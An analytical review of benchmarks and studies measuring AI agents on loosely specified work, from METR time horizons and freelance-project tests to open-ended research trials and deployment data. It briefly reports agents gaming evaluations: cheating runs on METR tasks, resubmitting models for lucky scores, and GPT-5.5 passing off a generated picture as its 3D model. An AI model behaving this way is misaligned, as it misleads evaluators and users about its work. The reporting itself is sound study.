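Critics object that METR's tasks can't support conclusions about much messier work. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic to show much about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals may change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

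We can't extend this slope to much messier tasks. A task with a messiness of 12 has 8.8 more features than the average METR task. At 8.1 percentage points per feature, its success rate would be 71 points lower, which for many tasks would mean a rate below zero. The relationship must therefore stop being linear at some level of messiness, but the data don't show which.

Messy features may also hurt performance more together than separately. An agent can cope with unstated criteria if it can start again after a bad guess, and with irreversible mistakes if it knows exactly what to do. When a task has both features, the agent gets only one attempt and has to guess some of the criteria. A task with 12 of the 16 features will probably include combinations like this.

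The total also doesn't show which features a task has. Two tasks that each score 8 could have no feature in common, and one of them could have a clear goal. By a rough count, the manager's monthly report has at least six of these features: it is real work, has no automatic score, must serve an implied purpose, has unstated criteria, offers no ready way to check the result and requires the agent to gather information. Its score would fall within METR's range, but that doesn't make it much like METR's tasks, which all have a scoring program.

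In METR's defence, models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them as fast as on the rest for more than two years. If current methods couldn't overcome messiness, progress might have slowed even on tasks with messiness scores between 4 and 8. Kwa and colleagues claim only that they found little evidence of slower progress, and they don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to automate software jobs.

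### METR's limits of measurement

In its January note, METR also cautions that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. For example, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. It adds that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, likewise objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't measure reliability.

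Another limitation, according to the note, is that none of the tasks involves an extended exchange with a person. A three-year horizon would therefore leave it unclear whether a model could do a three-year job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. Carrying out a vague request often depends on such feedback.

The people whose times define a task's length are skilled but new to the project, so they lack the context an experienced employee would have. On a few of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff, and models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. One problem, which required simple comments in ten files, took a staff member five minutes and a contractor 93, and models never solved it in about 30 attempts. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to eight hours of work for a newcomer than for an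 experienced employee.

Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that cannot be tested with the public data.

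By 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks. A model's time horizon can be measured only if it fails enough of the tasks in the suite, and METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

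METR gave three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures lengthens the horizon. METR considered none of the estimates robust. Even with automatic scoring, the result depended heavily on people's judgement of whether the model had done what the task intended.

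METR couldn't reliably measure the strongest models' time horizons on clean tasks, so it couldn't measure how far their horizons on messier tasks lagged behind. Its comparison of messier and cleaner tasks ends in May 2025, before any of these models existed.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring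 philosophical arguments. These results show that a gap remained in late 2026, but one round of tests can't show whether it was closing.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If so, the delay for real work isn't constant. But he compares company records with extrapolated horizons, not measured ones, so some of the growing gap may come from the extrapolation.

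## Tests built from paid and everyday work

Several groups have built tests from real work, including projects that clients bought from freelancers and requests that people sent to AI assistants. Clients write briefs to get their own work done, whereas METR writes its tasks to test models. A client may ask for something "sleek" or "engaging" and leave the rest to the person they hire.

### Freelance projects and a professional's version

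The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 240 finished projects, mostly by paying freelancers on the marketplace Upwork for samples of past work. The projects include animations, building plans, product designs, music, games and data analysis. They took the professionals an average of 28.9 hours, although half took 11.5 hours or less. The average cost was $633.

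In one project, a client wants to advertise a new design of earbuds. The client asks for five "short, engaging animations" and the 3D models used to make them, and supplies five pictures. The animations must show four features, such as a stem that swaps out for a fresh battery. The client doesn't specify how long the clips should be, what should move, or from what angle it should be shown. The professional reported spending 60 hours on the job.

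An agent receives the brief and the client's files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They forgive minor flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

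| Agent | Reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 20.83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 21.25% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464* both report 16.1% for Fable 5. The October figures come from Scale Labs' ranking of 22 October.

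Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no margins of error. If the October scores are shares of 240 projects, Opus 5.5 succeeded on 51 and Astra on 50, each with an estimated margin of about five percentage points. That margin is too wide to rank the two, but a rise from 6 projects to 51 in a year can't be due to chance.

Better test conditions explain some of the rise. In 2025, agents that operated a desktop computer had one hour per project by default. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized each result as a demanding client would. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. But longer time limits and more software weren't enough. Claude Opus 4.5 already had both and scored only 3.75%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review from the research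 organisation Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

The human verdicts look fairly reliable. The researchers audited every success, and when two of them re-examined a random 50 projects, they found no AI work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. Evaluators also agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

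An AI judge did much worse. The Center for AI Safety calibrated one on work by earlier models, where it matched the human acceptance rate of about 3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. To judge a 3D design properly, an AI judge has to operate the same software as the agent that made it, or it will miss problems like the one in a bathroom design by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a view of its actual 3D model, which was malformed and had no textures.

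### Media tools or loose briefs

A low automation rate doesn't show that agents misunderstand their clients. In roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents, 45.6% of the results were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing or unfinished parts, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different in each view. (One result could have several faults.) Ambiguity in the brief can't explain why some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

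Agents failed on some precise briefs and succeeded on some loose ones. One client wanted a copy of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, and supplied a photograph and a table of specifications. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but it had crude prongs, and the Center for AI Safety doesn't think a client would accept it. Another client wanted two "fun" Halloween advertisements, a brief that left far more to taste, and Manus made acceptable ones in 2025 with an image generator. The tools probably explain the difference, because image generators were good at posters, while agents were still poor at building 3D models and checking them by eye.

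Project length also seems to matter less than the medium. In METR's tests, models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but on RLI their success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

The loose briefs may still have hurt the agents' results, because "poor quality" could include competent work that misjudged what the client would like. To separate the difficulty of doing the work from the difficulty of interpreting the brief, researchers would have to give agents the same project with a loose brief and a detailed one, as Huang and colleagues did with their computer tasks. Mazeika and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

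They also removed much of the vagueness before testing began. They excluded categories of work that consist mainly of open-ended contracts or require contact with the client, and checked that each brief and its files were enough to complete the project. The standard prompt included the instruction "Do not ask any questions." An agent working on the earbuds still needs taste and skill, but it doesn't have to discover that a file is missing or that the client wanted something else.

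Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, and this selection also makes the test harder. An automation rate of 21% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

### Office work with full and reduced context

OpenAI's GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, and models score much higher on it. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to prepare a quotation from a price list, following international standards that it must find online. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

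For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled results, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties).

Later models have probably improved on this. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 leads GDPval-AA v2, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with a rating of 1,861, more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5. But Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA uses an AI judge to compare models with one another and doesn't include the professionals' work, so its ratings can't be used to update the 74% figure.

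Each GDPval prompt contains the full context of the task. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to work out the context and "understand what to work on", so they also tested prompts with less context, and the model's performance fell. This result agrees in direction with AM-Bench. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss a better agent could have avoided, because a professional with the reduced prompt might also have done worse, or asked a question, which GDPval's single exchange doesn't allow.

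Full context doesn't remove every unstated requirement either. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which no manager would think to prohibit. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to view its files as images and check them thoroughly. With this prompt, the squares disappeared, the share of slide decks with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 could evidently recognize some of these faults once it looked for them, so agents can meet some unwritten standards by checking their work, without knowing more about the user.

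### Folders full of irrelevant files

In GDPval and RLI, the agent receives only the files it needs. In APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor, the agent also gets duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. The 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours each. In one task, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under the European Union's privacy law. The folder holds the details of the breach, but also files about another client and privacy laws from outside the EU.

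The lawyer's question is clear, so the difficulty comes from the context. On APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports 43.5% for Claude Opus 5 on single attempts.

The tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference between 43.5% and GDPval's 74% to the messy folders. Mercor's experts used language models to make their tasks harder, and an AI judge checks the answers against a rubric instead of comparing them with a professional's work. In the standard harness, the agent must also manage 79 tools, many of which just wrap software that the model could use directly. Brand and Burnham suspect that a simpler harness would raise the scores.

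### Delegating tasks and replacing jobs

Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three tests improve. But they say that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions. In each test, the agent receives one fixed request, works alone and submits one set of results, whereas workers usually discuss the goal, get feedback and take account of company policies that the brief doesn't mention. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI to change these professions much as coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less of the work by hand and spending more time planning, delegating and checking the results.

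This argument applies best to GDPval, and Patwardhan and colleagues concede much of it. They describe their tasks as precisely specified and leave out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. For example, an account manager whose AI prepares perfect quotations still has to find out what the client needs.

APEX-Agents answers part of the objection, because it tests whether an agent can pick the right documents from a cluttered folder, as employees do every day. The clutter is artificial, and Brand and Burnham say they can't tell how realistic it is. The agent still has nobody to consult, and the consultant who wrote the request had already decided what question to ask.

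The argument is weaker for RLI. A client who hires a freelancer has already delegated the project, so if an AI does it equally well for less money, the freelancer loses that job. Brand and Burnham accept that self-contained tasks are more realistic for freelancing than for office work. But freelancers also win clients, discuss sketches and make revisions, which RLI doesn't test. The freelancers also supplied the briefs after finishing the work. Mazeika and colleagues tried to keep the clients' original wording, but a brief written or tidied afterwards may include details that the client settled only during the project.

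The objection doesn't depend on the low scores of February 2026, so the later gains haven't refuted it. An automation rate of 100% would show that AI could carry out any project of this kind from a sufficient brief, but not whether it could help a client work out such a brief.

### Personal errands among stale records

A short request can be answerable if the missing details are in the user's files. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 everyday tasks of this sort, based on the common themes in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. The median request has 43 words, and the median workspace has 188 files, including emails, calendars, receipts, chat logs and outdated web pages.

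In one task, the user asks the agent to "pick one dinner spot for Zainab tonight after work" and to write a short note naming the files that decided the matter. The agent has to find the rest of the specification in 180 files:

- One guest can't eat shellfish, including shrimp paste, and another can't eat sesame.
- Zainab must be back online by 8:45, and the group wants to keep to its usual spending.
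- A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private event.
- A free table at a Thai restaurant turns out to be at the more distant of its two branches.
- Zainab has asked that nobody quote a friend's private message.

Across all models and settings, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts. This is good evidence that they can recover constraints the request doesn't mention, at least when the folder contains the information they need. The task is also a fairer test of that ability than AM-Bench's missing-constraint tasks, where agents had no way to find the deleted rules.

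But only 152 of the attempts passed. An attempt has to meet every criterion in its rubric, and 331 failed solely because the note didn't name all the required sources. The user had asked for the files behind the "decisive budget/timing call", and the rubric required five particular records. A real user might have been satisfied with two or three. Under this scoring, a note that omits one of the five records gets the same failing result as a note that sends four people to a closed restaurant.

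Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses between 7 and 20 November 2026, for a total of 53,100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of attempts on average across the harnesses, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. Astra passed all three repeats on 48.8% of tasks (54.7% in its best harness, Codex) and at least one repeat on 75.1%. It therefore succeeded every time on about half the tasks, failed every time on a quarter and gave mixed results on the rest. An owner who delegates the same kind of errand every week would notice the mixed results most, because one success does not guarantee another.

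Some of these failures reflect strict grading. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources, Astra's score rose to 70.5%. Also removing those about outdated information raised it to 74.7%, but recognizing an outdated record is part of the work. GPT-6.1 Sol, which judged 90 of the 100 tasks, also made mistakes. People disagreed with 16 of the 80 failures they checked and 12 of the 198 passes. In a separate check, 40 unchanged results were judged repeatedly and six received both a pass and a fail, so part of the inconsistency may come from the judge.

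More than half of the rubric criteria concern safety, which here includes protecting private information and meeting other obligations. On a task about freight bills, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. On another task, 79.5% failed to make sure that somebody would collect a child from school, a figure that includes answers that didn't mention the collection. Among the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed a safety criterion, and a user who checked only whether the main job was right would have missed these failures.

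### Goals that are still undecided

RLI's evaluators judge the finished work as a whole, so its rising scores suggest that agents are getting better at meeting standards that clients don't write down. In ShellBench, the best agents often find a user's unstated constraints in old messages and calendars. ShellBench has only one set of results, from a single month, so it can't show how fast this ability is improving.

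In all four tests, somebody decides what counts as good work before the agent starts. If the manager's monthly report were a GDPval-style task, she would explain what "more useful" meant and attach the figures. For RLI, the evaluators would have a finished report that she had already accepted. Mercor's experts would add an old copy of the sales spreadsheet to the folder, and ShellBench might include the finance department's rule about published totals in an email from March. An agent could do well on every version without dealing with a manager who realizes only after reading the first draft that the report should be for her sales staff.

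## Open-ended research as a test

Nobody can fully specify a research task for an agent, because part of the work is finding out what a good answer looks like. A researcher starts with a broad aim and may not know for weeks whether an approach is working. A failed experiment could mean that the idea is wrong, that there was too little data or that the code has a bug, and each calls for a different next step. The researcher therefore has to revise the plan as findings come in.

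### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The people who wrote the paper, who have already spent months on the question, then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

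The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first, "Personas", asks whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's parameters. The second concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as clinical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new records differ from its examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the records change in harmless ways.

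Both requests are much more precise than "make our monthly report more useful". The TabPFN question even lists the alarm's inputs and output. But it leaves open the method, what evidence would answer the question, and when the work is good enough. The test is therefore more about working out how to reach a clear goal than about guessing what a user wants.

The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. Each agent had six days (five, plus an extension), $3,000 in model credit, a separate GPU budget and full web access. Each could start subagents, including one that reviewed the finished PDF as a conference referee would, and could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times: to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline and to ask for more readable papers.

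The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas, but the agents did badly when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

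### What the logs show

The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, after testing on data that it had mostly altered artificially. Failing a test on such weak data is poor evidence against an idea. Because the agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, they discarded the best ones first.

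More than 100 hours remained, but the TabPFN agent never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals could offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent could have given the problem to a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts, but it rarely used subagents to start again, though it used them routinely for other work. The instructions may have contributed, since they required a paper and didn't let the agent report that it had nothing worth publishing.

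The agents received plenty of criticism but weighed it poorly. Their own referee never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the experts made later. For example, it complained that the Personas agent had "hand-picked" its traits, and David Africa, the human reviewer, later made the same complaint. But the agents treated the most damaging objections much like the minor ones, usually responding by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing service, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

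The agents also left much of their budget unspent. The Personas agent used just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check the balance at any time. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again.

Some of the failures involved explicit instructions. Both papers exceeded a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the best outside reviewing service, but only one agent used it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents lost track of such instructions as the harness condensed their long histories.

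### Weighing two rejections

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have favoured their own approach to the question. In a comment he said he wouldn't put in a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". But the main faults, such as treating six failed attempts as proof that something is impossible, don't depend on the reviewers' taste.

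The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap. The original researchers had months, and nobody gave another experienced researcher the same question and six days. Many people might also fail to write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in that time. The logs are therefore better evidence of poor judgement than the scores, because a person with a rejected draft and money and time left would probably have kept working.

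A bug in the harness may have made the results worse. It forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. To check whether this explained the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The new agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found and used a real dataset in which the records had changed, a significant improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution.

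In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay on the results, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI and say they want "adversarial collaborators" in future studies. They published the logs and reviews so that others could check their interpretation, but withheld the detailed material for the paper that was still private.

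The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. In November 2026, METR found that its staff could use none of the evaluations designed by models. Designing evaluations is a different task, but the result suggests that the weakness hadn't disappeared by then.

### The same model with a score to improve

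Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when its research had a measurable target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used it to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattering agreement with the user and inventing facts. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

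1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It proposes a new way of training the small model and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test data.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the result and posts it for all five agents to see.

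On each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of the fractions closed across benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another gives 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give 42.5%. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

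The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, improved results on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But they didn't eliminate the problems. In two runs on flattering agreement, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each one. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison wasn't equal, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts and so was partly due to luck.

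People had already done the work that the agents failed at in the shadow evaluations. They had decided which behaviours mattered, chosen the benchmarks and set the conditions for a valid result. These choices were important because methods that the agents developed against only one benchmark didn't work well elsewhere. The agents knew after every attempt whether they had made progress, so they could abandon a bad idea without having to judge it themselves.

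Agents can also exploit a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents usually abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that such research may produce results that look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. A rejected conference paper does little harm by comparison because everyone knows it failed.

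### New mathematics

Chen and colleagues' agents mostly refined known techniques. When they worked on the problem of flattering agreement, 98% of their methods were versions of the same one. Mathematics is a better test of whether AI can produce something new when success is well defined.

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. Its then-unreleased model Astra found the arguments, and people worked with it to write them up. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten proofs were fully written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens in total.

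A much larger release followed on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, measured in ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent.

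Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version by then. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the result is new or important. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the work, because OpenAI had released neither the model nor the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about solving problems with a single agent as unverified until outsiders can repeat the work.

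The 372 groups aren't a success rate, since OpenAI chose which results to publish. Still, about one group for every 11 problems can be very useful in mathematics, because mathematicians can discard a failed proof once they find the error, and Lean can do much of the checking. But if an agent wrote 11 papers about TabPFN and only one was sound, an expert might need days with each paper to find out which.

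### The laboratories' own measures

AI companies can observe much more research than outsiders can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

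The two differ in roughly the way a specified task differs from a vague one, and OpenAI's figures suggest that people still did much of the specifying. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but high-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. This may understate how much planning they did, since a decision takes fewer words to write than a program. Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

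An intervention could be a correction, an answer to a sensible question or a change of mind by the researcher, and OpenAI doesn't separate these. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The success rates are therefore probably least informative about open-ended work, where outcomes are hardest to judge.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures who leads the work, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", which means it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no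 measured area had reached AL5.

A high-level prompt leaves more to the agent than detailed instructions do, so the rise is some evidence of progress on loosely specified work. But Anthropic's staff and Claude share much context in code, documents and earlier discussions, and a short prompt can be quite precise to a reader with that context. Anthropic also built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models for the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

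Neither measure shows how much faster research is going. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part 100 times faster than people while nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(0.74 + 0.26/100)). This is an example of Amdahl's law, which *AI as Normal Technology* uses to argue that the parts AI can't yet do may limit overall progress.

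### Checkability, length or novelty

The three research projects differ in several ways at once:

| Project | Duration | Needed a new result? | Guidance during the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | Six days | Yes | Opinions from AI reviewers | Experts rejected both papers |
| Automated alignment researchers | Up to 48 hours | No, a better score was enough | A score after each attempt | Improvement on all ten behaviours |
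| Mathematical manuscripts | About three hours of computing per result | Yes | A precise statement to prove | Hundreds of claimed results, some with errors |

How easily the work can be checked fits the results best. It also fits an earlier project by Kirgis's team, in which a similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. Novelty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the mathematical proofs had to be new too. Total running time doesn't explain it either. Chen and colleagues also ran agents for a week on larger models, longer than either shadow evaluation, and those agents made steady progress too.

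Task length could still matter in another way. In the main experiments, the alignment agents began a fresh session for each attempt and kept their results in a memory file, so the harness split a long project into many short ones. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to sustain a single argument for days. Time-horizon measurements suggest that models do worse on longer tasks even when a program can score them.

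To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change one feature of a project at a time. The TabPFN question would suit this well. One group of agents could work on it as before, while another submitted each version of its alarm for scoring on a hidden collection of real datasets. Both groups would use the same model, harness and budget, and experts would review all the papers without knowing which group wrote them. If the score led to much better papers, the lack of a reliable check was the main obstacle. If the agents produced a better alarm but still couldn't explain why it worked or what was new about it, the difficulty would lie more in scientific judgement. Repeating the test with a one-day question, and with one whose answer was already known, would measure the effects of length and novelty. Giving human researchers the same questions and deadlines would show how much of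 the difficulty comes from the questions themselves.

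## What deployed systems show

Researchers chose the tasks in all the tests described so far. Companies that run agents have records of the tasks users choose, how long an agent works before someone steps in, and sometimes what happens to the result. These records cover far more work than any benchmark, but they rarely include a full specification of what the user wanted, so it is harder to tell whether an agent was right to stop and ask or to carry on.

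### How long agents work unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also samples 998,481 tool calls, such as editing a file or sending an email, from agents that other companies built on Claude through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own product, but it sees only separate tool calls from other companies' agents. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them.

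A turn in Claude Code lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users was doubling. The rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition played a part. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

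Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that this isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn. METR's tasks also have clear goals, whereas a user with a vague goal may sensibly keep turns short to check how the agent has interpreted the request and to work out the goal. Short turns therefore don't necessarily mean that the agent has unused ability.

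### Questions and interruptions

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions. The table gives the most common reasons for each.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
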